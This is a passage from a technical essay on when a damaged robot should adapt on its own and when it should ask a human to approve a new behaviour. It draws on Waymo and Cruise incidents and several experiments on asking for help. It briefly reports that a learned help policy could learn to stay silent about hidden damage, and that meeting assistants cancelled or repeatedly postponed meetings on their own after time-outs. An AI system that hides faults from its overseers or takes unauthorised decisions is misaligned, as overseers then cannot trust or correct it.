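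A mission that can safely wait for human help at one point may be unable to at another. On 4 July 2015, ten days before it was due to fly past Pluto, NASA's New Horizons probe went into safe mode. Messages took nine hours to make the round trip, but engineers restored normal operation within three days. For the flyby, they set the software to recover from a fault and continue with its programme instead of waiting for help, because the probe could not turn round and try again. A Mars lander can't wait for help either, because the descent takes about seven minutes and the lander would crash if it paused halfway.

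### Reaching safety and resuming work

The drone and the Mars rovers differ in how much the machine has to do before it can wait safely. A damaged robot may need to change its behaviour just to reach a safe state, and may need to change it again to go back to work. Adapting to reach safety ends once the robot can wait safely, while adapting to resume work has no natural end, and its main benefit is getting the work done.

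The difference in exposure is large. Suppose a new gait has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an injury in each minute of use. If the robot uses it for 30 seconds to get off a walkway, the risk is 1 in 20,000. If it uses the gait for an eight-hour shift, the risk is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁴⁸⁰ ≈ 4.7%

That assumes the risk is constant, but heat and wear would probably raise it over a shift. For example, the undamaged Go2 overheated after 19 minutes, but it would have crossed a corridor without overheating.

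A robot can also reach safety with a worse gait than it needs for work. With one leg missing, Cully and colleagues' hexapod still moved at 0.04 m/s with its old tripod gait. If it moved roughly straight, it could get two metres away in 50 seconds, while the search for a better gait took a median of 66 seconds across the four kinds of damage. Aiming for 90% of the best available speed makes sense for a robot that is going back to work, but one that only has to clear a doorway could stop searching at the first gentle movement that gets it out of the way.

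Some organisations already treat the immediate response to a failure separately from the return to service. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 requirements from standards, regulations and research papers. In its example scenarios, a robot that fails enters a safe mode or alerts a person, and a person authorises the restart. At Cruise, the response depended on the severity of the fault. A car with a tolerable fault in a safety system could finish its trip under stricter limits and return for repair, but received no new trips. A car with a more serious fault pulled over and parked, and one that had lost its main driving system stopped in its lane.

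Those ranks measured how well the car could still drive. On 2 October, the taxi could drive normally when it hit the woman, so the ranking gave it no reason to stay still until her body made a wheel slip. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Physical AI*, a survey of robots that use learned models, that a robot must distinguish estimated quantities from confirmed outcomes. The taxi estimated the location of the impact from a glimpse of one leg, then acted as if that location had been confirmed.

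Whether a damaged robot should move without sign-off depends on whether it can safely stay as it is. A safer destination isn't enough to justify moving, because almost any movement could be said to have one, including the taxi's. If the robot can hold its current state, moving to a better one is a convenience, and it can ask first. If it can't, it should go to the nearest place or posture in which it can wait. For a hexapod on a quiet floor, that may mean lowering its belly to the ground rather than limping 200 metres to its dock.

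A successful emergency movement is weak evidence that the robot can return to its job. A drone that has landed safely on three rotors, for example, should not take off again on that basis alone. Normal work involves different conditions, the emergency was short, and nobody has inspected the damage. Engineers could make permission to use an emergency gait or controller expire once the robot reaches safety, and keep that gait or controller out of the robot's stored skills until someone has reviewed it.

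## What human reviewers catch and what waiting for them costs

Reviewing an emergency gait is worthwhile only if the reviewer can add to what the robot has measured. Suppose the five-legged robot has crawled to the side of a corridor and proposes a new gait for the rest of its round. The operator may know that a school group will come through at eleven, which the robot's sensors can't detect. She may also know that the inspection can wait until Thursday or that the storeroom has a spare leg, and in either case even a good five-legged gait may not be worth the risk. Engineers could give the robot a calendar and a stock list, but only if they foresaw the need.

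A person beside the robot can do more than a remote operator can. Genua, Boguslavskii and Li (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation*, point out that a remote operator can't move a cable off the floor or pick up an object too big for the robot's gripper. Someone in the room can do both quickly. A technician there can also grip a damaged leg and feel whether it wobbles.

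### What a remote reviewer misses

A remote reviewer depends mostly on the robot's own sensors. If a crack in a hip joint changes neither the camera image nor the motor current, the reviewer has no more evidence of it than the robot does. She could have the robot slowly put weight on that leg and compare it with the opposite leg, but this is another trial and could lengthen the crack.

*Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues, 2025) describes a robotic arm that tightens bolts on pipe joints, for use in places such as nuclear plants. An operator has to check a torque reading and a camera image and approve each step before the next one begins. The team acknowledges that a step can pass both checks and still leave a faulty joint.

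In one test, the team simulated a broken bolt driver, and an experienced operator tightened the bolt by remote control instead. The operator succeeded in 19 of 20 trials. In the other trial, the arm collided with itself and the operator did not notice, although the screen showed the position of the whole arm. One operator's results can't establish a general error rate, but they show that a person can miss information on the screen.

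### Three experiments on asking for help

Three experiments from 2026 measured what people contribute when a robot gets stuck. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026), 20 people supervised a four-legged robot exploring an outdoor area while also checking the labels it gave to objects it detected. Each person did three ten-minute sessions in random order. One had no alerts. In another, fixed rules triggered an alert, for example when the robot had moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds. In the third, a policy trained on simulated missions requested help when a person was likely to improve the robot's progress.

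| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Time from alert to recovery | – | 14 s | 11 s |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The difference in recovery time was not statistically significant, and participants' trust in the robot did not clearly differ between sessions. But fewer, better-timed requests let the robot explore more, and participants felt less burdened.

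Jiang and colleagues did not measure safety. They trained their policy with a reward for exploring new ground and a penalty for sending an alert if nobody helped and the robot made progress anyway. A policy trained this way could learn not to send an alert about a cracked leg if the robot can still walk quickly on it. The participants mostly noticed trouble when the robot stopped, slowed down or went over the same ground again, and a robot that has compensated well for its damage may do none of these things.

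In *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures*, Hasegawa, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) studied two robots that collected rubbish in a mock home. A language model planned the robots' actions. If a robot failed to find or grasp an object, the model could request that a person take over by remote control. The person then described what they had done so that the model could update its plan.

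Twelve participants each spent 25 minutes in three conditions. They collected an average of 2.7 of the six pieces of rubbish with full remote control and 1.6 with help on request. With no help, the robots collected nothing because they kept repeating failed actions. The difference between the first two conditions was not statistically significant, but a test with only 12 people could easily have missed a real difference. The workload questionnaire showed no clear differences between the conditions. Everyone did the conditions in the same order, so practice and tiredness may have affected the results.

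Human help also introduced a hazard. The two robots collided while one operator was returning the arm to its starting posture. Hasegawa and colleagues discuss such collisions as a reason for lost time, but they did not measure safety.

Genua and colleagues studied who should receive a request. Their 20 participants worked in pairs, one at a remote screen and the other in the room wearing an augmented-reality headset. Both solved Sudoku puzzles while a nursing robot collected medicines and ran into staged failures, such as a package too large to grasp. The system assigned each failure either at random or to the person whose abilities, past results and current workload suited it best.

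With matched assignment, the pairs resolved 85% of failures within a time limit, compared with 69% under random assignment. The whole task took 572 seconds instead of 633. Remote operators met the limit in 55% of their cases, up from 40.5%, while those in the room met it almost every time under both methods. The difference in how long the two people spent on failures fell from 132 to 34 seconds, and they solved Sudokus at the same rate under both methods. This experiment did not measure safety either. The system also has to know in advance how much physical and mental effort each kind of failure requires, and nobody can supply those figures for unforeseen damage.

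All three experiments are about helping a robot that is stuck, when almost any progress is an improvement. Sign-off is needed when a robot has already found something that seems to work, and the reviewer is mainly there to refuse it if it is dangerous. None of the experiments gave participants a dangerous proposal to refuse, so we can't use them to estimate how many a reviewer would catch.

### Approving without checking

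Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion without checking it properly. Reviewers asked to approve new gaits are prone to it because most of the gaits will probably be acceptable. If 5 proposals in 1,000 are dangerous, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99.5% of the time and may go months without any sign that they are not checking properly.

A robot's owner could measure what share of dangerous gaits human review stops by mixing simulated proposals known to be dangerous in with the real ones. If a reviewer rejects 12 of 20, the review stops roughly 60% of dangerous gaits, though with so few cases the true figure could be between about 36% and 81%.

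In one test, Pagliara and colleagues deliberately shifted the arm's estimate of the bolt's position by just over 4 cm and had the operator approve it. The operator saw on camera that the arm was starting to move to the wrong place, stopped it and completed the step by remote control. Because the team staged the mistake, the test doesn't show how often people make it. It does suggest that the first movement after an approval should be slow enough for the reviewer to stop it.

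Reviewers can also answer a simple question wrongly. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus. According to the NTSB, its software sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the taxi drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. The error was not clearly due to automation bias, since the software had not suggested an answer. Another car had passed the bus just before the agent replied, which may have misled the agent.

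The taxi's software relied on the person's incorrect answer. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, covers seven companies that operate self-driving vehicles, all of which claimed their software would ignore dangerous advice. The report argues that the school bus incident casts doubt on this claim. A damaged robot should check an operator's approval against its own measurements. If the operator replies that the floor is clear but the robot's lidar detects something at knee height, the robot should stay where it is and ask again.

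### How long an answer takes

The companies that gave figures to the senator's office reported average one-way signal delays of 80 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo's delay was 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those overseas. These delays matter a great deal when someone is steering a vehicle remotely, but when someone is deciding whether to approve a gait, most of the delay comes from the time the person takes to decide.

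In their simulations, Genua and colleagues assumed from an earlier user study that a remote operator takes 40 to 90 seconds to resolve a failure and a person in the room takes 10 to 50. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, the robot was making progress again 11 to 14 seconds after an alert, but the participants were already supervising it. An operator who has been working on something else must first find out where the robot is, what it was doing and what has changed. None of the three experiments measured that step separately.

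Cully and colleagues' hexapod took a median of 66 seconds to find a new gait. A remote operator could easily take that long to answer a request for sign-off, and longer if no operator is free.

### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025), and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. Sometimes the car also sends a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published a few days later, explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment. They had worked well in smaller power cuts.

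Waymo (2026) gave its California regulator a fuller account in January. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account, drawing on emergency services records.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Waymo's cars begin to detect dark signals |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters arrive at the substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
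| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, but a stationary Waymo blocks it and it arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
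| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives most reports of stuck cars |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. The company counted more than 7,000 successful crossings at dark signals that day and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though ordinary traffic or other drivers caused some of the stops. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved cars 62 times. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved, but the city recorded at least four such incidents.

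The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Its emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. SFMTA cautions that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut, and that busy staff probably left many incidents unreported.

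Each waiting car was following a cautious rule to stop and ask when unsure. The rule depended on quick answers. When answers slowed down, the cars obstructed a road, and the people affected included a patient waiting for an ambulance, who had nothing to do with the request.

Waymo's accounts don't include how many of the 7,000 crossings had a person's approval or how often agents told a car not to go, so we can't conclude from the crossings that the checks were unnecessary. All seven companies refused to tell the senator's office how often their remote staff intervene. Without these figures, outsiders can't compare the harm the checks prevented with the harm the waiting caused.

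Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden surges in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a whole area as without power, so that cars there need fewer confirmations. A state law that took effect in July 2026 requires companies to let emergency workers reach a person by phone within 30 seconds. That month, ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reported that the mayor wanted statewide standards for emergencies and major events, after Waymo cars were involved in gridlock on the Fourth of July.

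### When one fault strikes many robots

As of February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 (Waymo, 2026). Such a ratio can work well as long as the vehicles need help at different times, but the power cut gave hundreds of them the same problem at once.

The same thing could happen to a fleet of walking robots. Suppose a company has 200 robots and four operators, and each request takes an operator three minutes. Together, the operators can answer 80 requests an hour. On a normal day they receive 20 an hour, so a robot rarely has to wait. Then a cold night stiffens the same badly made knee joint in every robot, and all 200 ask for approval within half an hour of starting work. By the end of that half hour, the operators have answered 40 requests and 160 are waiting. The last robot in the queue waits

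160 / 80 = 2 hours

even if no other requests arrive. To answer everyone within the half hour, the company would need 20 operators, five times as many as usual.

Hiring enough reviewers for the busiest morning of the year would be expensive. Also, the event that damages the robots may affect the reviewers too. An earthquake could injure operators and cut their connection to the robots. Waymo's own facilities lost power on 20 December.

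Answering requests one by one may also be the wrong approach. Some of the stranded robotaxis were blocking others, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. If six damaged robots are stuck in one corridor, the operator should probably start with the one nearest the exit, even if its request came last.

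The company could group similar requests, so that an engineer examines one robot with a stiff knee and applies the decision to the rest. This would make the queue much shorter, but a mistake would affect 200 robots instead of one. Some robots might also have the same symptom for a different reason. A reasonable compromise is to approve the new gait for a few robots, watch them for an hour and then extend the approval to the rest.

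Engineers also need to consider what happens if every robot waits at once. People can walk around one robot lying on its belly in a wide corridor, but thirty could block an evacuation route, even though each is in what its engineers tested as a safe state.

### What to put in a request

The requests in the experiment by Hasegawa and colleagues were short, such as "The target object could not be found, so please grasp it instead". That may be enough for picking up a towel, but a person who has to approve a new gait needs to know more. For the robot in the corridor, a useful request might contain the following.

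| Part of the request | Example |
|---|---|
| Suspected damage | The middle left leg does not respond and its motor draws no current. The leg may have come off, or a cable may have broken. |
| Proposed behaviour | Walk 40 metres to the dock on five legs at 0.1 m/s. |
| What the robot has tested | Six trials of five seconds each on dry, level concrete. No falls. The robot drifts 10 cm to the left for every metre it walks. |
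| What is unknown | Whether the left hip is cracked, how hot the other motors will get, and whether the gait works on the wet ramp near the dock. |
| If nobody answers | The robot stays on its belly, blocking half the corridor. Its battery lasts three hours. After 30 minutes it alerts the site manager. |

The example separates what the robot has measured, such as the missing current, from what it has inferred, such as a lost leg. It also lets the reviewer see that the proposed walk would take almost seven minutes, while no trial lasted longer than five seconds. She might approve the first ten metres and ask for the motor temperatures before the robot goes further.

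A robot's software can't reliably list what its data leaves out. Engineers can write a standing list of conditions that the robot has no sensor for, such as cracks, loose bolts and damaged insulation. Reviewers will soon stop reading a long list that never changes, so each sign-off request should include only the items relevant to the suspected damage.

The wording of the question matters too. A reviewer can press an "approve" button without looking at anything, but a question such as "How many people can you see within three metres of the robot?" requires her to look, and the robot can compare her answer with its own count. She should also be able to reply that she can't tell, so that she doesn't have to guess when the image is blurred and the queue is long. More careful questions take longer to answer, which lengthens the queue, so it makes sense to save them for movements that could hurt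 someone.

An approval can also go out of date. If the reviewer saw an empty corridor at 10:58, her approval is of little use once a school group arrives at 11:00. The request should record when the robot took the image, and the approval should lapse if someone enters the area or the robot does not start within, say, 30 seconds.

It is easy to overlook what happens when nobody answers a request, because on most days somebody does. Several companies told the senator's office that their vehicles are often designed to pull over, or reach a similar state, if they can't communicate with a remote agent in time. The software also has to handle a long queue, which is different from a lost connection. On 20 December, some of Waymo's cars stayed at the junctions while their requests waited. If each request includes how long the robot can safely wait and whom it is obstructing, the system can put a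 robot blocking a fire exit ahead of one on an empty floor.

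## Deciding when to ask

A robot's engineers have to decide which adaptations are worth a request for sign-off, because even a well-written request takes up a reviewer's time and keeps the robot waiting. Requests about every small change would swamp its operators. But if the robot never asked, it would be relying on safety tests done before the damage changed its body.

### The argument for asking

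The case for sign-off has five premises.

1. Engineers approved the robot on evidence about its undamaged body.
2. The damage, and the adaptation to it, make that evidence invalid.
3. The robot cannot replace the evidence by itself.
4. A person can supply what is missing, and in time.
5. Waiting for that person is safer than acting.

If all five are true, the robot should ask before it uses the new behaviour. But each of them is false in some situations.

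Engineers sometimes have evidence about the damaged body too. If they have tested a drone's controller for the loss of a rotor, their approval covers that fault, as long as the drone identifies it correctly.

The old evidence can remain valid after damage. For example, a safety filter set for weak brakes remains valid until the brakes become weaker than that setting allows for. The evidence may also have little to do with the robot's body. A locked cage still protects the people outside it if the robot inside loses a leg.

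A robot can sometimes gather evidence alone, for example by testing its brakes on an empty floor, but not about a crack it has no sensor for. A person can't always help either, because the operators may have a two-hour queue or the camera may not show the crack. Waiting is also not the safer choice for a humanoid in mid-stride or a robot blocking a fire exit.

What the robot should do depends on which premise fails. If the old evidence still holds, or the robot has replaced it, the robot can use the new behaviour without asking. If nobody can help in time, or waiting is dangerous, stopping to ask is pointless, but that doesn't make the new behaviour any safer. The robot should then make the least risky movement that gets it somewhere it can wait, and it may have to stay there until someone collects it.

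### Putting numbers on the choice

Some of these premises are partly true. A reviewer will notice some dangerous gaits and miss others, and waiting usually carries some risk. One approach is to compare the expected loss from asking with the expected loss from not asking.

Let p be the chance that the new behaviour is unsafe, L the loss if it is, and q the chance that a reviewer notices. L counts only the loss beyond what a justified refusal would cost, such as the price of fetching the robot. Asking prevents a share q of the expected loss, so it is worthwhile when

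p × q × L > D + S + R

D is the loss caused by the delay, S is the expected loss from standing still, and R is the expected loss from the reviewer refusing a safe behaviour.

Suppose a five-legged robot is lying in a corridor and proposes a new gait for the rest of its round. The figures here are illustrative. With p = 0.05, q = 0.6 and L = 100,000, asking saves 0.05 × 0.6 × 100,000 = 3,000. Ten minutes of delay at 50 a minute costs 500, and the risk that someone trips over the robot adds 100. If the reviewer refuses 2% of safe gaits, and each refusal costs 10,000 for a rescue, R is 0.95 × 0.02 × 10,000 = 190. Asking therefore costs 790 in total, which is less than the 3,000 it saves, so the robot should ask.

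| Situation | Saved by asking | Cost of asking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a corridor, p = 0.05 | 3,000 | 790 | Ask |
| On stairs, where stopping risks 5,000 | 3,000 | 5,690 | Move to safety, then ask |
| In a corridor, p = 0.005 | 300 | About 800 | Continue |

Stopping on the stairs to ask would add more risk than it removes. The robot can ask from the landing instead, which adds little risk because it would have to walk there anyway to carry on. The reviewer can still prevent most of the danger, which lies in the rest of the round.

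It also helps to work out how far each figure would have to change to alter the decision. For the robot in the corridor, asking is worthwhile if p is above about 1.3%. With p at 5%, asking is worthwhile even if the reviewer notices only one unsafe gait in six, but not if the expected wait is longer than 54 minutes.

The new gait may be unacceptable even when asking is not worthwhile. When no reviewer is available, q is zero and asking saves nothing. But if p is 0.3, walking on has an expected loss of at least 30,000, three times the cost of a rescue, so the robot should stay where it is. Whoever chooses L also has to put a price on a broken leg, and that choice largely determines the answer.

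*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) makes a similar comparison for a robot that has failed at a task and can either carry out the repair that fits its own diagnosis or first ask a person one question. If its diagnoses are right 40% of the time, the average penalty is 7.0 for acting and 5.4 for asking, so it should ask. At 80% accuracy, the penalties are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. These figures assume that the question itself adds 3 to the penalty, which puts the break-even accuracy at 59%. If the question adds 6, the break-even accuracy falls to 24%, and if it adds 10, the robot should never ask.

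The decision to ask should depend on the robot's own accuracy, so a robot that can't diagnose the fault reliably should ask even if some other software could. Unlike the simpler rule above, the paper's formula also includes the possibility that the person answers wrongly. A reviewer who tells a damaged robot to lean the wrong way could cause an accident that the robot would have avoided.

### Requests triggered by novelty or risk

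To use the rule, the robot needs an estimate of p. In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), a robot learns a task by imitating a person and hands over control when it needs help. It uses novelty and risk as substitutes for p.

One method measures novelty by training several policies on different samples of the same demonstrations. If the policies propose very different actions, the robot is probably in a state unlike those in the demonstrations. Risk is 1 minus the estimated chance of completing the task from the current state, with slower completion counting for less. The robot asks for help if either measure exceeds its threshold.

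Deciding when to ask requires both a check for unfamiliar states and an estimate of risk. A robot may have brought a fork close to a person's mouth many times, but the movement still leaves little room for error. The risk estimate is reliable only in states similar to those in the training data, so the robot also needs the check for unfamiliar states.

The supervisor sets the thresholds indirectly, by choosing the share of time steps at which the robot may ask. If the supervisor chooses 1%, the software sets each threshold so that 99% of the states the robot has already visited fall below it.

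In simulation, the robot had to pick up a ring and place it over a peg. After training with ThriftyDAgger, it succeeded alone in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 after training in which the person chose when to step in. Without either the novelty or the risk measure, it succeeded in 49. Ten people then each supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory game. The robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with the next best methods.

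Damage would make both thresholds unreliable, much as it does those of a failure detector. If the thresholds were set using data from the intact robot, the damaged robot may ask constantly. If the software recalculates them from recent steps, limping will count as normal, and the robot will again ask about only the most unusual 1%, however dangerous the rest are.

The request budget reflects how much time the supervisor has rather than how dangerous the situation is. Hoque and colleagues suggest lowering it at night, when fewer operators may be available. That is reasonable for an undamaged robot learning to route cables, but a robot with a broken leg is no safer at night. If fewer people can answer, the damaged robot should spend more time waiting in a safe state.

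This method's definition of risk also covers only task failure, not harm to people. The learned help policy of Jiang and colleagues has the same limitation.

### Calibrated requests

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method that lets the user choose how often the robot should succeed. Suppose a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and the counter has both a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model proposes several next steps and gives each a confidence score. KnowNo discards the options below a cut-off. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose.

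The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, the method that many failure detectors use to set their alarm thresholds. Ren and colleagues collected 400 example situations and labelled the right answer in each. For a target success rate of 85%, they set the cut-off so that the right answer scored above it in slightly more than 85% of the examples. If the cut-off is 0.3 and the model gives the plastic bowl 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.35, both are above the cut-off, so the robot asks. If the plastic bowl gets 0.8 and the metal bowl 0.1, only the plastic bowl is above it, so the robot acts without asking.

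The guarantee doesn't require the model's confidence to be accurate. A worse model leaves more options above the cut-off, so the robot asks more often. In 50 trials of sorting toy food, a physical arm succeeded in 74%, against a target of 75%, and asked for help at 58% of steps. Without help, it succeeded in 38%. With a simpler way of setting the cut-off, it succeeded in 72% and asked for help at 72% of steps.

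As with failure detectors, though, the guarantee no longer holds once damage makes new situations differ from the calibration examples. Even ordinary wear can weaken it. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists worn hardware and drifting sensors among the reasons such guarantees do not strictly hold in use.

Damage also breaks a more basic assumption. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that KnowNo's guarantee depends on the robot being able to carry out the actions it proposes. KnowNo measures uncertainty about which action to take, but a damaged robot may be more uncertain about whether it can perform the action. For example, a robot with a seized wrist may be rightly certain that the person meant the plastic bowl, and so pick it up without asking for help and drop it.

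Engineers could recalibrate the method with data from the damaged robot. Labelling 400 examples took Ren and colleagues an hour and a half for single decisions and about four hours for sequences. The damaged robot would first have to collect the examples by making many of the movements whose safety is in doubt.

### Comparing the change with the robot's ability to adapt

Another possible trigger is a change too large for the robot to adapt to in time. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, expresses this as the ratio

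ρ = A / C

A, the adaptation required, is the distance between a summary of current conditions and a forecast of that summary a short time ahead. One neural network produces the summary from recent movements, and a second produces the forecast. C, the adaptation achievable, is based on earlier changes after which the system got its safety violations back below a tolerated level within a set time. A cautious designer sets C well below the largest of these changes.

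When ρ exceeds 1, the software tightens its safety limit in proportion to the excess. Suppose C is 2 and the forecast change is 3, so ρ is 1.5. The software might then reject any action with a predicted risk above 0.3, instead of the usual 0.5. A filter replaces a rejected action with the permitted one that has the lowest predicted risk, or with a cautious fallback if none qualifies. The software can also use the ratio during learning by subtracting a penalty from the reward for risky actions.

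Tomashevskiy tested this on a simulated car that had to merge onto a motorway while the traffic changed in density, speed and aggressiveness. The table gives the share of time steps with a safety violation, averaged over ten training runs.

| Use of the ratio | First 1,000 steps after a change | Worst 1,000 steps | 3,000 to 5,000 steps after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9% | 8.4% | 7.0% |
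| Penalty during learning | 5.6% | 4.2% | 6.0% |
| Filter on actions | 5.1% | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| Both | 4.4% | 5.4% | 4.0% |

The ratio reduced violations, but using it in both ways was not always better than using the filter alone. The test also provides little evidence about a single sudden change, because the traffic had a 50% chance of changing at every step. The 1,000 steps after one change would typically contain about 500 others. Tomashevskiy does not fully report how well the car did its task.

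A companion paper, Tomashevskiy's *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026), combines the ratio with two other adjustable limits. Average violations fell from 165 with no limits to 4.8 with fixed limits and 1.6 with the adjustable ones, while the average reward fell from 178 to 119 and then 110. The software read the traffic conditions directly from the simulator, which a physical robot could not do. Tomashevskiy warns that the method may fail when a change is abrupt or unlike any seen before, and losing a leg is likely to be both.

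Neither method involves asking a person, but engineers could easily make the robot request sign-off when ρ exceeds 1. They would have to calculate ρ from the change that has just happened, because a leg can snap too suddenly to forecast. They should also be careful with C, because the robot's record includes only the dangers somebody measured. A robot that has recovered well from many changes gets a high C and would rarely ask for sign-off, but if engineers counted collisions and not joint wear, a high C is no evidence that the hip will last.

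### What if nobody can estimate the risk?

All these triggers depend on data from before the damage, which raises a serious objection to the rule. When the damage is unforeseen, nobody knows p. A robot that calculates p from models of its old body may get a precise figure that is badly wrong, and the rest of the calculation then makes that guess look rigorous.

The figure would indeed be unreliable, but the decision depends only on whether p is above or below the break-even point, which was about 1.3% for the robot in the corridor. To be 95% confident that p is below that, engineers would need about 225 runs of the same job without an accident. After eight such runs, p could still be as high as 31%. If the possible loss is large and waiting is harmless, a robot with unfamiliar damage will therefore rarely have enough evidence to skip the request.

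If the possible loss L is small, the decision may not depend on p, because asking could save at most q × L even if the gait were certain to be unsafe. For a 2 kg robot in a locked cage whose worst accident would mean a loss of 500, that maximum is 300, which is less than the loss of 600 from the delay and the risk of stopping in the example. Engineers can often work out an upper limit on L from the robot's mass, its speed and who is nearby, without understanding the fault.

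Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied a mathematical version of the problem in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. Their agent must avoid irreparable mistakes and can ask a mentor what to do. They proved that, in general, any algorithm either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if standard online learning methods could learn the mentor's way of choosing, the agent can ask less and less often and, in the long run, do nearly as well as the mentor.

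A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), describes the basic idea behind such a method. The agent acts if its situation is close to one the mentor has already advised on, and otherwise it asks. It doesn't need to know the probability of a catastrophe, which it couldn't observe anyway, since it can only see whether one happened. Under this rule, a damaged robot would use movements close to those an operator has approved for the same damage, and ask about the rest.

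These results assume a mentor whose advice is worth following, but an operator looking at a blurred image may know no more than the robot does. The objection is strongest here. If a crack in the hip is invisible to everyone, q is close to zero and asking for approval achieves almost nothing. The robot should then stay where it is and request an inspection, because someone who examines the hip can find out what neither the robot nor the operator knows.

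### How long to wait for an answer

A robot that asks also needs a plan for when nobody answers. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) studied this problem in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, using software assistants that managed meetings for a research group at the University of Southern California. Each assistant had to either decide for itself whether its user would attend a meeting on time or ask the user.

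In an early version, each assistant waited five minutes for an answer and then decided by itself. One assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting after one such time-out. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed time-out with what they call a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of who decides and for how long. In their notation, H(5)A means that the human has five minutes to decide, after which the agent decides. The letter D stands for an action that buys time, such as postponing the meeting, so DHA means postponing it, asking the user, and deciding alone if no answer comes. They compare strategies by expected value:

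EU = ∫ P(t) [Q(t) − W(t)] dt

P(t) is the probability density of a decision at time t, Q(t) is the expected quality of that decision, and W(t) is the penalty for waiting until then. An action that allows more time for the decision reduces W but has its own penalty.

The agent should take the decision back when the expected loss from waiting longer exceeds how much better the human's decision is likely to be. Time already spent waiting doesn't count. In the corridor example, the reviewer's decision is worth 3,000 − 190 = 2,810 more than acting without it. Waiting loses 60 a minute, including the risk that someone trips, and an answer takes ten minutes on average, so the expected loss is 600. If the chance of an answer in the next minute stays the same, the expected further loss is still 600 after half an hour of silence, so the robot should keep waiting.

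Scerri and colleagues reach the same result for any agent that was right to ask, as long as the harm from waiting grows steadily and the chance of an answer stays the same. In practice, the harm may grow faster if the battery is nearly empty or the corridor fills with people, and the chance of an answer may drop if the robot's radio link is down.

In one version of the model, giving the user more time to answer helped most when the chance of an answer was moderate. Extra time made little difference if the user was unlikely to answer, and the agent didn't need it if the user was likely to answer soon. A damaged robot that moves off the stairs gives the user more time and also removes a danger, so the move can be worthwhile even if nobody answers.

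No single strategy was always best. Users took about five minutes to answer at their desks but about an hour on a handheld device, so the assistants changed their strategy as users moved around. Users could also forbid particular decisions, regardless of the calculation's result. Similarly, the owner of a damaged robot could allow it to move aside after a long wait for an answer, but forbid it from ever approving its own return to work among people.

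### Trying, keeping and returning to work

Zhou and colleagues separate accepting a change from authorising physical operation. Acceptance determines whether the robot keeps the change for later use. Authorisation allows the robot to operate under stated conditions, and is required even for restricted trials that only collect evidence. Gao and colleagues make a similar distinction for new policy weights. Engineers have to validate the weights before releasing them, and releasing them does not by itself put them into use on any robot.

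For a damaged robot, this means three decisions with different risks, so the rule can produce a different result for each. The figures are again illustrative.

| Decision | p | q | L | Saved by asking | Cost of asking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make eight slow trials in an empty, closed corridor | 0.05 | 0.3 | 10,000 | 150 | 790 | Try without asking |
| Keep the new gait for future faults | 0.02 | 0.6 | 50,000 | 600 | 100 | Ask |
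| Return to work near people | 0.05 | 0.6 | 100,000 | 3,000 | 790 | Ask |

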